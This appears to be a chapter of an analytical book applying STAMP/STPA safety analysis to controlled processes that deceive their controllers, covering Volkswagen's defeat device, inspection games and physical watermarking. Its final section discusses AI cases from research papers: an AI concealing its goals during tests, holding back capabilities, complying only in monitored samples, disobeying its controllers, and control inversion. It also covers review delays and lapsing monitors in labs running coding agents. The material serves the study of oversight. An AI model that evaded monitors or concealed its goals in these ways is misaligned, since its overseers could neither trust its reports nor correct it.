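The diagram also helps explain a change that Volkswagen made to its software in 2014. Around 2012, hardware had failed in some of the cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cause was extra stress on the exhaust system from running in test mode. They changed the software so that the cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test, which it now did partly from the steering-wheel angle. In STAMP's terms, they improved the feedback to a controller whose process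 model was unreliable, which was a sensible engineering remedy but made the loss worse.

The software tracked whether EPA's test procedure was under way, but it had no model of what EPA believed or would conclude. On its own, it resembled the thieves' trap in the cash machine. The Volkswagen staff who prepared explanations for the regulators were the ones predicting what the regulators would infer. Analysts normally draw a company as a single box early in STPA, which here merges software that recognises a test with people who reason about the regulators.

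Even with the boxes separate, "test in progress" looks like any other entry in a process model, such as "aircraft has landed". The notation cannot mark that the entry refers to the box above, or that it affects the feedback that box will receive. The staff's entry "EPA believes the cars comply" would also look like any other entry.

### The upward arrow as a control action

The third drawing reverses the roles, with Volkswagen's staff as the controller and EPA as the controlled process. Test results and explanations are the control actions, and the regulators' certificates, questions and follow-up tests are the feedback. The staff's process model represents what the regulators believe.

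The reversed loop meets all four of Leveson's conditions for control. The staff had a goal, to keep selling the cars. They had a model of EPA, and they could affect its state through what they submitted. They could also observe EPA through the regulators' questions, which the Justice Department describes as increasingly specific and detailed, so the company learned something from each round about how much the regulators had worked out.

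The reversal also lets the analyst examine Volkswagen's control actions in STPA's third step. One unsafe control action is "Volkswagen provides passing test results for cars that exceed the limit on the road". To explain why Volkswagen provided those results, the analyst must then examine its goals, control algorithm and beliefs about EPA.

Drawing Volkswagen above EPA misrepresents authority, which Leveson and Thomas make part of control and show on the diagram's vertical axis. Volkswagen couldn't order EPA to do anything, while the government could and did make Volkswagen pay billions of dollars. Anyone who used the reversed diagram to assign responsibility for clean air would confuse the company's role with the regulator's.

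Leveson's four conditions don't mention authority, so which reading is right depends on what "control" means. If a pilot declares a false emergency to get an earlier landing slot, his message is feedback under the handbook's rule, as a genuine declaration would be, but a control action under the four conditions. Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry lists lobbying together with accidents, hearings and government reports, though lobbyists send information to change what the legislature does.

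Leveson and Thomas say that confusing control actions with feedback does little damage, and this largely holds for the Volkswagen results. Treated as control actions, the results could be withheld when EPA needed them, given when they should not have been, or given too late. Treated as feedback, they could be missing, wrong or delayed, which is almost the same list. But when a control action goes wrong, an analyst using STPA examines the process model and control algorithm of whoever issued it, whereas when feedback goes wrong, he usually looks at sensors and channels. He can still get to the sender's beliefs by asking "why?" often enough, but the method doesn't lead him there.

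### The nested model in symbols

Let *s* be the answer to "do the cars meet the limit on the road?" *R*(*s*) is what the regulators believe about *s*, and *V*(*s*) is what the Volkswagen staff who knew about the software believe about it. *V*(*R*(*s*)) is then what those staff think the regulators believe. The depth of a model is the number of nested believers, so *R*(*s*) has depth one and *V*(*R*(*s*)) has depth two. Lefebvre used a similar shorthand, in which *Tx* is X's image of the scene *T*, and *Txy* is Y's image of that image.

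The next table gives these values for the three stages of the case. The beliefs are inferred from what each side did. The entry for *R*(*V*(*s*)) in the middle column is based on the Justice Department's description of California's regulators trying to work with Volkswagen to find the cause.

| | 2009 to early 2014 | After the road measurements of March 2014 | After September 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
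| *s* | No | No | No |
| *V*(*s*) | No | No | No |
| *R*(*s*) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| *V*(*R*(*s*)) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| *R*(*V*(*s*)) | Yes | Probably doubtful | No |
| What Volkswagen sends | Passing test results | Innocent technical explanations | Admissions |

Only the bottom row changes. Between the left-hand and middle columns, the cars stayed just as dirty and the staff knew it just as well, but the messages changed because the regulators' belief had changed. This applies the earlier test for shaped feedback to a real controller instead of a hypothetical one.

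Two more rules are needed to describe how the staff chose their messages. The regulators have a way of reading messages, *u*, which turns an old belief and a new message *z* into a new belief. They also have a control algorithm, *a*, which turns a belief into an action. An ordinary process sends a message that depends on its state alone, apart from random error:

*z* = *h*(*s*).

A strategic process has its own estimates of the two rules, *u′* and *a′*, and looks for a message that satisfies

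*a′*(*u′*(*V*(*R*(*s*)), *z*)) = the action it wants.

The true state *s* matters only in so far as it limits which messages the process can send or get away with. Reflexive control, as Timothy Thomas defines it, is a search for such a *z*.

In a STAMP diagram, *u* and *a* are in EPA's box. Volkswagen's estimates of them, *u′* and *a′*, belong in its own box as part of its process model, because Leveson holds that a process model includes the ways the process can change state, and here the process is EPA. Volkswagen's process model therefore contains a model of EPA's whole controller.

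### Beliefs as entries in a list

Some analysts write a process model as a list of variables. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016), which presents a method for testing software, includes only the variables that affect whether a control action is safe. For aircraft brakes, these might be "landed" and "skidding". The paper draws on John Thomas's context tables, which list combinations of the variables' values.

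A belief can go into such a list like any other entry, and at depth two this is probably the easiest way to represent it. But the tables grow quickly. Suppose *s* has two values, yes and no. The regulators can believe either value or be unsure, which makes three possible states. The staff can attribute any of these three states to the regulators or be unsure which is right, which makes four. A table of every combination has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 rows, and another level of belief with five values brings it to 120. With three separate facts instead of one, the depth-two table has 24³ = 13,824 rows, compared with 216 at depth one. An analyst would strike out most of these rows as irrelevant, but would have to decide which ones.

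A list of beliefs also leaves out the rules for updating them. Volkswagen's staff had to know which message would keep EPA believing that the cars complied, and the row "EPA believes the cars comply" doesn't show that. The 2016 method partly deals with this by turning a software controller's process model into a statechart, a diagram of states and the transitions between them. A statechart of EPA's beliefs inside Volkswagen's process model would show *u′*, but it would be a diagram within a diagram, which few readers of a control structure expect.

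### Where the nesting stops

On 25 September 2015, EPA announced that its compliance checks would include screening for defeat devices, the legal term for equipment that bypasses a car's emissions controls. Let *t* be whether a test is in progress, and *C*(*t*) the car software's model of *t*. Screening makes sense only if the regulator considers the possibility that the software can detect a test, written *R*(*C*(*t*)). After the announcement, a carmaker who wanted to cheat would also have to consider the screening, which is *V*(*R*(*C*(*t*))), at depth three. A regulator could then go to depth four.

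The regress could continue indefinitely, but STPA looks for scenarios in order to find constraints and remedies, so another level is worth adding only if it would change one of them. In the plain loop, knowing that *R*(*s*) was false was enough to suggest road testing. Adding *R*(*C*(*t*)) shows that a better laboratory cycle might not help. A further level doesn't always help, though. A carmaker that assumed in 2010 that EPA was screening would have planned around screening that wasn't happening.

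Formal models of interacting agents handle the regress more strictly. The closest to this problem is the interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the true state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after each observation, and chooses the actions with the best expected payoff over time. In the interactive version, each state also includes a candidate model of the other agent, with that agent's beliefs, goals and ways of observing. The first agent predicts what the other will do by working out what each candidate would do.

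The nesting ends at level 0 by definition. A level-0 agent treats the other agent's behaviour as noise in the environment, a level-1 agent reasons about level-0 agents, and so on. In the plain loop, EPA is a level-0 agent because it treats Volkswagen's results as readings from an instrument that may be inaccurate. Each further level requires more computation. An agent that considers ten candidate models at each level has on the order of a hundred planning problems to solve at depth two.

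Unlike the diagram, an interactive POMDP includes the rules *u′* and *a′* and a way to calculate which message to expect from a strategic process. But it needs numbers that nobody at EPA had, such as the probability that a carmaker would cheat and how much it would gain by cheating. Leveson and Thomas point out that control structures often include components, especially people, for which no executable model exists. An interactive POMDP also does not record who has authority over whom or who must enforce which constraint.

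Neither the formal model nor the diagram can supply a possibility that nobody has thought of. If the regulator's list of candidates doesn't include a car that recognises a test, the model gives that possibility a probability of zero, and updating never raises a probability of zero.

### A fixed diagram of a changing contest

A control structure shows who can send what to whom, but the columns of the Volkswagen table differ mainly in what each party believed. EPA's diagrams for 2009 and early 2015 would therefore have nearly the same boxes and arrows. The one new arrow would be for the university's road measurements, feedback that came from outside the loop EPA had designed.

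Leveson recognizes that control structures change over time, particularly those that include people. She says analysts should record the assumptions behind the analysis so that audits can check them, and should revisit the analysis when someone plans a change or after an accident. She also discusses John Thomas's point that automated controllers' control algorithms stay fixed between updates, whereas people adjust theirs as they learn. For example, a driver supervising cruise control changes how he drives as he gets to know the car.

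Volkswagen's staff adjusted their model of the controller partly by changing the cars' software. The 2014 software was fixed, like any other program, but people who had learned from the hardware failures had rewritten it. They installed it in existing cars as an update, which they told regulators would improve durability and emissions. A planned and disclosed change like this should make an analyst revisit the analysis. But Volkswagen, the controlled process, had written the description of the change, so an analyst who relied on it would have expected the cars to become cleaner.

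A dated series of diagrams recording the parties' beliefs at each stage would help, but it would show the contest only as the analyst understood it at each date. California and EPA opened formal investigations in September 2015, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint release by EPA and the California Air Resources Board. An analyst could not have filled in the middle column of the table with any confidence before then.

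### Prose or new notation

One answer is that the diagram is good enough, since STPA never expected it to show everything. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document process models and any important assumptions beside the drawing. They also admit that a control structure typically leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are, and nobody concludes that STPA can't deal with fire. Causal scenarios are written in prose, which can easily express beliefs about beliefs. The Volkswagen scenario takes one sentence: because the cars' software recognises the published test, EPA certifies cars that exceed the limit on the road, and the staff who installed the software expect EPA to take a laboratory pass as proof that the cars comply on the road.

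That sentence covers everything, including the depth-two belief, but it is easier to write after 2015 than before. The reason to extend the notation is to prompt the analyst to think of it. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing a control structure can make undiscovered flaws painfully obvious. An analyst can easily spot a controller with no feedback arrow, but not a carmaker with a model of its regulator. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes both kinds of arrow as helping to keep the system safe. That is a fair account of their purpose, but it gives an analyst no reason to ask what else the sender might want from an arrow.

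People have extended STAMP before, when a subject seemed to need it. The 2023 paper on self-adaptive systems lists Young and Leveson's extension to cybersecurity, two extensions to human and organisational factors by Stringfellow and France, and one for electronic medical records. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* adds a component for a person's psychological state, which it notes is uncommon in a STAMP control structure. These precedents show that the notation can be extended, but not that a mark for nested models helps analysts find more hazards. Testing that would require giving the same system to teams with and without the mark.

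Full nesting, which copies each controller into the box of every component that models it, would obscure the control structure, and the handbook puts a lot of effort into keeping early diagrams simple. Reading every upward arrow as a control action would be nearly as bad, because most feedback comes from parts such as wheels and valves, which have no goals.

A small extension to the control diagram seems worthwhile. The vertical axis would keep its meaning, and arrows would still be labelled as feedback. If a feedback message would change were the controller to read it differently, the analyst would add a dashed line from the controller's box back to the sender, labelled with what the sender knows about the controller. For Volkswagen, the line to the software would be labelled "recognises the test cycle", and the line to the staff "expects a pass to be taken as proof". The dashed line would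 be a reminder to redraw that loop in reverse on a separate sheet and run STPA's third step on it. Deeper levels of belief would be described in the text instead of the diagram.

The mark would still depend on someone suspecting the sender. Lawmakers had already suspected that a car might behave differently under test, and the Clean Air Act prohibited defeat devices before Volkswagen sold any of these cars. But EPA added screening for them only in September 2015. An analyst who had to decide whether to draw a dashed line for each arrow would at least have had to consider the prohibition and the laboratory results together.

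## Safeguards that do not depend on an honest process

Suppose a company treats a town's sewage and releases the cleaned water into a river, and a government inspector decides each month whether the plant may stay open. Disinfecting the water costs money. The company sends the inspector its own readings, and its managers know which readings will satisfy him. In STAMP's terms, the inspector is the controller, and the company and its plant are the controlled process, which may act strategically.

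The inspector can protect the river with a physical constraint, which works whatever he believes about the plant. Measurements that the company can't influence protect his feedback, and audits on unpredictable days keep the company from preparing for them. He can also include what the company knows about him in his process model.

### Constraints that need no information

Putting the plant's outlet downstream of the town's drinking water intake would protect the town the way a mechanical limiter protects a centrifuge. Untreated sewage then couldn't flow to the taps, even if every reading the company sent were false.

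Such a constraint can't adapt to the state of the process, so it has to suit the worst state. If the river can safely dilute 50 tonnes of discharge a day in winter but only 10 in a dry summer, a pipe that limits the discharge without anyone measuring the river must limit it to 10 tonnes a day all year. The constraint also protects only against the losses its designer considered, so the position of the outlet doesn't protect people who swim downstream.

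Some safeguards rely on information even though they seem independent of it. The lock on the Tupolev's thrust reversers, for example, depended on the wheel switches. Other safeguards depend on the process for their power. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery that malfunctioned in 2013. A system was designed to clear smoke by moving valves, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves didn't move. An analyst should ask which signals and supplies a safeguard needs, and whether the process provides any of them.

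### Channels the process cannot write to

Where a decision does need feedback, a sensible rule is to get at least some of it through a route the process can't influence, like the one independent sensor in the earlier Bayes calculation.

The protected sensor doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is skipping disinfection. He puts a cheap sampler in the river, which misses an undisinfected discharge 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. One clean result lowers his estimate to about 3.4%, which no number of the company's own readings could do.

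Engineers often try to protect a channel with encryption, which can show that nobody altered a message in transit. But Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, point out that an attacker can heat a temperature sensor so that the encrypted message carries a wrong reading. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, argue more broadly that credentials and keys separate honest parties from adversaries on a network, but in the physical plant any authorised party is a potential adversary. One of their examples is Maroochy Shire in Australia, where a disgruntled former employee of the sewage company issued commands that caused a series of faults.

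So the inspector needs to own the sampler, maintain it and collect the results himself. Even then the company could influence the results by diluting the discharge whenever a technician comes to change the bottles. Moving the sampler further downstream would make this harder, but the sampler would also pick up pollution from farms along the bank. A second sampler upstream of the outlet would help, since the inspector could subtract what others had put in. Neither sampler would detect sewage the company took away by lorry.

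### Unpredictable audits

An audit can show the true state of the plant, but only at the time of the visit, and inspectors can't visit constantly. Game theorists have studied how often they need to go. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a model in which an inspector verifies that another party is keeping a legal obligation it may have an interest in violating. The ideal inspection scheme induces the other party to comply.

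Let *g* be what the company gains by skipping disinfection in a month without an audit, and *L* what it loses if an audit catches it. Complying brings it nothing either way. If the probability of an audit is *p*, skipping is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*,

which is positive only while *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 10%. At an audit rate of 5% the company gains 0.5 a month by skipping, and at 20% it loses 1. The same threshold follows from a more general formula that von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives for any payoffs with this structure.

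The inspector's own costs don't affect the threshold, but they tempt him to stop visiting. If the company always complies, every visit looks like a waste of money, but if he stops, the company does better by skipping disinfection. Suppose a visit costs him 1, a month of undetected sewage costs him 20, and a month in which he catches the company costs him 10 plus the visit. If neither side can commit in advance, then in equilibrium he visits 10% of the time, the company skips disinfection 10% of the time, and he loses 2 a month on average. If he commits in advance to visiting 10% of the time, or slightly more, the company has no reason to skip, and he pays only for the visits, about 0.1 a month.

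Von Stengel suggests that the inspector could commit with a "roulette wheel", a device whose odds the other side can verify. The company cannot realistically do the same, because it would have to announce that it intends to break the law.

### When the 10% is not enough

The simplest version of the game assumes that an audit always catches a violation, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) calls the perfect capture assumption. If audits catch only half of violations, the necessary audit rate doubles from 10% to 20%, and if they catch fewer than one in ten, no rate is high enough. False alarms also raise the necessary rate, because they punish the company even when it complies. With a 5% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the necessary audit rate is about 11%.

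The result also depends heavily on *L*. If being caught costs the company only as much as it hoped to gain, the inspector has to audit half the time. If the only penalty is an order to start disinfecting again, *L* is zero and he has to audit every month. *L* may also be close to zero for a company near bankruptcy, whatever the fine, because it can't pay.

The gain can vary too. In a month when the disinfection unit breaks and the repair would cost 20, the threshold is 20/29, or 69%, if the penalty is still 9. Von Stengel discusses a similar problem with thefts of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft may be the one that completes a bomb. In his model, the inspector can use one schedule throughout only because the penalty rises in proportion to the gain.

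Finally, the company must not be able to guess the schedule. An audit in every tenth month gives an average rate of 10%, but a company that knows the pattern can skip disinfection in the other nine months at no risk. Even partial knowledge can make skipping pay. Suppose the inspector audits 20% of months, twice the threshold, but a clerk in his office warns the company of three visits out of four. In a month without a warning, the chance of an audit is only 5.9%, which is below the threshold. The chance of an audit given everything the company knows must therefore exceed the threshold.

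The company can also count visits. Suppose both sides know that the inspector has one visit a year. With the same *g* and *L*, von Stengel's solution gives a 1 in 21 chance of a visit in each of the first eleven months and a 10 in 21 chance in the last. The company complies until the visit and then skips disinfection for the rest of the year, an average of about 3.1 months. The low odds deter it before the visit because the model ends when the inspector catches a violation, so the company would also lose the later months when it could skip disinfection without being caught. If the inspector instead drew lots every month, with a 10% chance of a visit regardless of earlier visits, he would make only 1.2 visits a year on average, and the company would have no months without risk. His budget would have to allow for an occasional year with three or four visits.

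Random timing doesn't help if the company can change its behaviour once an audit begins, as Volkswagen's software did. If disinfection takes ten minutes to start and the inspector takes fifteen to get from the gate to the outlet, the company can always have it running before he gets there. He would do better to test samples taken before his visit. For example, a locked sampler could store one every day, and he could choose later which to test.

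### A random signal in the commands

An automatic controller that receives feedback every second faces a similar problem, because somebody may be replaying old readings to it. Stuxnet did this with 21 seconds of recorded data. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, Sinopoli compares the trick to intruders recording and replaying security video. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence now called physical watermarking. Liu, Mo and Johansson survey its versions in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*.

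A typical controller estimates the state of the plant, predicts the next readings, and raises an alarm if the actual readings differ too much from the prediction. The controller also uses the readings to update its estimate. When an attacker replays recorded readings, the influence of earlier estimates dies away in many systems, and the estimate comes to follow the recording. The alarm then goes off no more often than in normal operation. In the remaining systems, the estimate drifts away from the recording, which reveals the attack without a watermark.

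With a watermark, the controller adds a small random amount to each command and records it. For example, a controller that regulates the level of a tank might open a valve slightly more or slightly less than needed each minute, with equal probability. The true level responds to each of these changes, while a recording from yesterday reflects yesterday's changes. With perfect sensors, a recording would match twenty of today's changes by chance about once in a million tries. Real sensors are noisy, so the controller has to check for the watermark over many readings.

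The nudges make control worse, because without them the commands would have been the best available. Let σ² be the variance of the random signal at a single valve. Liu, Mo and Johansson give results that reduce to

control cost = *J* + *k*₁σ²

average alarm statistic during a replay = *m* + *k*₂σ²,

where *J* is the cost without a watermark, *m* is the statistic's average in normal operation, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the plant. The cost is a score that combines deviations from the target with control effort. Both lines rise in proportion to σ², so a watermark too weak to disturb the plant also adds very little to detection. In one example on a system of four water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues accept a 5% false alarm rate and a control cost 30% above the optimum. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, a paper on industrial control systems,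 openly describe such countermeasures as conceding control performance.

Some variants aim to degrade control less. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) adds a randomly delayed term based on the estimated state, and says only that this "holds promise" of better detection and better control. Another variant adds the watermark to each sensor's output and removes it at the controller, so it doesn't degrade control when there is no attack. However, it protects only the channel after the sensor, so it can't help if the sensor itself sends false readings.

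Watermarking fails against a deceiver who adds a false offset to live readings instead of replacing them, because the true readings still carry the watermark. If he also knows the system well enough to choose an offset that fits its dynamics, the alarm doesn't go off. The same weakness let the attacker on the power grid pass the consistency check. Weerakkody and colleagues suggest attaching extra components whose behaviour changes according to a secret sequence, so that the attacker can't predict how his interference will affect them.

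It also fails against anyone who can read the commands and calculate how an honest plant would respond. This is the more serious weakness when the process is strategic, because the process receives the commands. If the inspector orders the sewage company to raise its flow by 3% at two o'clock, the company knows what bump to write into its readings.

Satchidanandan and Kumar have each actuator add a secret random signal so that false sensor data can be detected. They prove that, under conditions that include honest actuators, a secure network and knowledge of how the plant behaves, even if all the sensors are malicious and work together, they can avoid detection only if the distortion they add has zero long-run average power. Because that average is taken over unlimited time, a brief false reading at a critical moment could still go undetected. The method doesn't distinguish a malicious sensor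 from a broken one, which fits Leveson's view that a designer often needn't know which it is.

For the sewage plant, the inspector would have to use a secret that the company can't learn in advance. He could pour a random amount of harmless dye into a town sewer and ask the company what its instruments showed. A correct answer would prove that somebody had read the instruments that day, but not that the disinfection was running.

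### Extra questions for the causal scenario step

If the process may act strategically, analysts looking for causal scenarios in STPA could add the questions below to their usual ones about feedback. The unsafe control action here is the inspector letting the plant stay open while it releases undisinfected water.

| Question | Answer for the sewage plant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| With the plant in the same state, would the message change if the inspector read it differently? | Yes. The company would report a different figure if the limit were different. | Treat the readings as claims |
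| Who can alter the message, choose whether to send it, or act on the sensor? | The company's staff can do all three. | Samplers that the inspector owns |
| What does the sender know about the inspector's rules and habits? | It knows the legal limit and his usual visiting days. | Draw the days by lot |
| What does the sender gain if the inspector is wrong, and lose if he finds out? | It saves 1 a month and risks 9. | Audit at least 11% of months, and more after a breakdown |
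| If the plant were unsafe and the message didn't show it, what else would? | Bacteria in the river, and low purchases of disinfectant. | Ask the supplier for its sales records |
| Who would gain if the inspector wrongly distrusted the company? | A rival that wants the contract. | Confirm a violation before closing the plant |

The supplier's records are useful partly because the company's motive is to save money. The company could buy disinfectant and pour it away to keep the records looking right, but then it would save nothing.

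The third question adds what the company knows about the inspector to the inspector's process model, so he can decide what to keep secret. He has to publish the limit, because an honest company needs to know what to aim for. He can keep the date of his next visit secret, because the company doesn't need it to comply.

### Steering a suspicious controller

One objection is that this suspicion gives an opponent something new to exploit. Reflexive control can work on a suspicious target as long as the target is predictable. The enemy at the two bridges could let the commander find a genuine order for the southern crossing so conveniently that he takes it for a forgery and moves his reserve north. Similarly, a rival of the sewage company could spread rumours that the company fakes its readings, so that when it truthfully reports a failing pump and asks for help, the inspector takes it for an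 excuse.

An opponent may also want the controller to stop a safe process. Damodaran and Rowe mention a tampered gauge that shows low pressure in a sound tyre. A rival could pour waste into the river just upstream of the inspector's sampler, and the inspector might close a compliant plant. The town's sewage would then flow into the river untreated.

The alarm rule affects how easy this is. If the inspector had ten sensors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and closed the plant whenever any one of them sounded, he would close an honest plant on 40% of days, and anyone who could write to one sensor could close it at will. If he waited for all ten to agree, anyone who could write to one sensor could hide a real danger. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, a person who controls only one can neither close the plant nor hide a danger, as long as the other two are right.

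The objection is strongest against a controller that reacts to whatever looks suspicious, as the drone did in the Carnegie Mellon wargame. The safeguards described here mostly don't react to suspicion. The outlet stays where it is whatever the inspector suspects, and if he picks his visiting days at random, rumours can't change them. He can add visits when something looks wrong, as long as he still makes all the random ones.

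If the sender would have sent the same message whether or not it was true, the controller should leave its estimate almost unchanged rather than believe the opposite. The commander who finds the suspicious order should return to what he believed before, which gives him no reason to move his reserve. A warning against the sender's own interest deserves more weight, so the inspector has reason to take the company's report of a failing pump seriously unless the company would profit from his believing it.

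Analysts can handle needless halts within STPA by listing "the inspector closes the plant while it is within its limits" as a second unsafe control action and asking the same questions about it. The usual remedy is to check when in doubt. After a bad sample, the inspector should visit the plant that day and close it only if the visit confirms the problem.

This reply works only if the controller has a protected channel and time to use it. The inspector can drive to the river, but an aircraft crew with two contradictory instruments and ten seconds to act has no time to check which is right. The crew must follow one of them, and someone who knows which one they will follow when in doubt can still control what they do.

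## Learned AI systems as the controlled process

In every strategic process discussed so far, the strategy came from people, such as the card player, MI5's officers or Volkswagen's staff. A learned AI system might be strategic without anyone having planned its strategy. Its developers adjust a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its rules one by one, so nobody can look up its control algorithm as engineers could look up the Mars lander's. Several groups have nevertheless used STAMP to analyse systems with a learned AI in the controlled process.

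### STPA on systems that learn

*From Silos to Systems* applies STPA to a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's four steps carried over well, but the components' roles were not fixed. For example, physicians are the controllers if they may ignore the sepsis alarm, but the program in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it.

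The study also describes a type of loss scenario as unique to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do before the safeguards are adapted. But pacemakers also came into wider use when doctors began to implant them in children, which suggests that the scenario isn't entirely unique to AI. In both cases the controller's process model goes out of date without anybody intending it. The sepsis program has no such intent either, because it is a linear regression and can't predict what a physician will conclude from its alarm.

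### Six mistakes about an AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) address more capable systems in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Their simple control loop covers only the period when the system is in operation. The controllers are people, such as employees of an AI service provider, and the controlled process is a system that contains an AI. The controllers can change the AI's standing instructions, add safeguards, replace the AI or shut it down. They get feedback by watching the AI or the system around it.

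The paper considers how an advanced AI in the controlled process could cause each part of this loop to fail, and gives six scenarios for the process model. The last column of the table below is added here. It applies the earlier test for shaped feedback, which is whether the message would change if the controllers interpreted it differently.

| What the controllers believe | What is true | Is the feedback shaped? |
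|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues the objective they meant | They rewarded something slightly different, and their tests don't separate the two | Not necessarily |
| The AI pursues the objective they rewarded | Training produced another goal that looks the same in the tests | Not necessarily |
| Testing has verified the AI's goals | The AI behaves well in tests and conceals its real goals until detection is unlikely | Yes |
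| The AI can do only what it did in tests | New abilities have emerged, or the AI held back | Only if it held back |
| The AI is capable enough for the task | It is weaker than they think | No |
| The AI will behave in use as it did in training | Conditions have changed, and monitoring missed it | No |

More varied tests are a sensible remedy for most of these mistakes, as a more realistic drive cycle would have been for an honest carmaker. They may not help with concealed goals, because the AI can behave well in the new tests too. Understated capability has two possible causes, so an analyst who writes only "the process model understates what the AI can do" has recorded the hazard correctly but still doesn't know whether a harder test would reveal the missing ability.

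In the unintended-goal scenario, and again when defining the controlled process, Barrett and colleagues say that the AI may include a process model of its controller, and that the controller's own process model may not account for this. The dashed line in the redrawn Volkswagen diagram would mark this nested model. They do not explain how an analyst could find out what the AI's model contains. They list such a model as a possible factor when an AI whose goals match its controllers' avoids control, so on their account having one does not prove bad intentions.

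### A hypothetical intelligence agency

The framework's example is an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any bomb threat. Human controllers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with information from other sources. The hazard is a threat that nobody identifies.

In one scenario, the agent can predict which chats the controllers will sample and complies with its instructions only in those. Suppose, for illustration, that each month the agent handles 1,000 chats and deliberately leaves 20 threats unflagged, and the controllers sample 50 chats. If the agent can't predict the sample, the controllers have about a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the 20 in a month, and about 95% over three months. If it can, they will never draw one. The comparison with other sources would then be the only remaining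 feedback the agent doesn't choose.

In the opposite kind of scenario, the process has the more accurate model and the controllers' distrust causes the harm. For example, the controllers tell the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain word. The agent learns that this would give the staff too many false alarms to handle, so it doesn't comply. The controllers notice, take this for a fault and force the agent to comply, which makes a missed threat more likely. The controllers could find it hard to tell this disobedience from the concealed kind.

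Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, but it was their own framework and they had made up the case. They call their table preliminary and do not claim it is complete. Nobody has shown that the framework helps a team with a real system find hazards it would otherwise have missed.

They cover a deceptive AI inside the controlled process, but not AI agents outside the system that subvert control, or people who do so from inside or outside. They also exclude interactions among several AI agents, regulators and managers above the controllers, and AI that assists or replaces the human controller. The framework therefore does not cover the military form of reflexive control, in which a human opponent tries to manipulate the controller, or the Red team of the 2026 wargame.

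### Control inversion

To address the possibility that an AI models its controller, Barrett and colleagues draw on the idea of control inversion, in which the AI comes to control the people who are supposed to control it. The term comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whose paper *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent AI agents would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built them.

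Aguirre says that meaningful human control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that people could not have this control over a superintelligence, a system far more capable than they are. First, control is adversarial, so people would be competing with a faster and better strategist. Second, even a system with the right goals would think too fast and too deeply for human control to mean much. Third, commercial and national competition pushes developers to delegate more and to neglect safeguards.

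His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time 50 times more slowly than her growing company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. As Clark (2025) summarises it in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by a member of the AI company Anthropic, the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around her and gradually move decisions to themselves so that the company can run at its own speed. Clark finds this "quite persuasive".

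In STAMP's terms, her process model is always weeks out of date, and her staff choose what goes into the summaries that update it. Every summary may be accurate. She still signs the orders, but on grounds her subordinates supplied. This resembles the reversed Volkswagen diagram, except that nobody has to be dishonest, and the staff may not even have a particular decision in mind. Their speed and their choice of what to report are enough to produce the effect.

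The analogy depends heavily on the speed ratio. A chief executive at half speed would hinder her company but could probably still run it, and we can't infer from the story what the ratio will be for a given AI. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have already applied STPA to cases where a weaker intelligence, such as a chief executive, controls a stronger one, such as an organisation of thousands. They add that AI may differ in speed, in how hard it optimises, and in how far deception can scale. They leave open whether their framework applies to superintelligence. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to draw one could still show designers that they should not build the system.

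### Coding agents in a laboratory

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is a narrower analysis that avoids the question of superintelligence. It considers a generic AI laboratory that uses its own AI agents to write code. The analysts reconstructed the laboratory from public documents, so it represents no particular company. Their control structure has, from top to bottom, a safety and security team, a software engineer, the coding agent, and the company's code. The agent is a controlled process for the people above it and a controller of the code.

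One unsafe control action is that the safety team stops an instance of the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger in time but needed somebody's approval, or the warning may have waited in a queue. Where the public documents specify a delay, human review begins around 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds could take another 180 in that time. When the warning arrives, the team's process model correctly describes only an earlier state of the process. This can happen even if the agent conceals nothing.

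Another hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. STPA identifies this state, and the analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to explain how a laboratory might drift into it. FRAM looks at how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to an accident. Exceptions to permission rules accumulate, review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. A new model may also be deployed overnight while the monitors are still set for the old one.

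Removing a monitoring rule that has never caught anything treats a lack of alerts as evidence of safety. As with the sensors earlier, this is reasonable only if an unsafe agent would probably have triggered the rule. FRAM can't help here, because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The analysts acknowledge that an agent that strategically adapted to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption.

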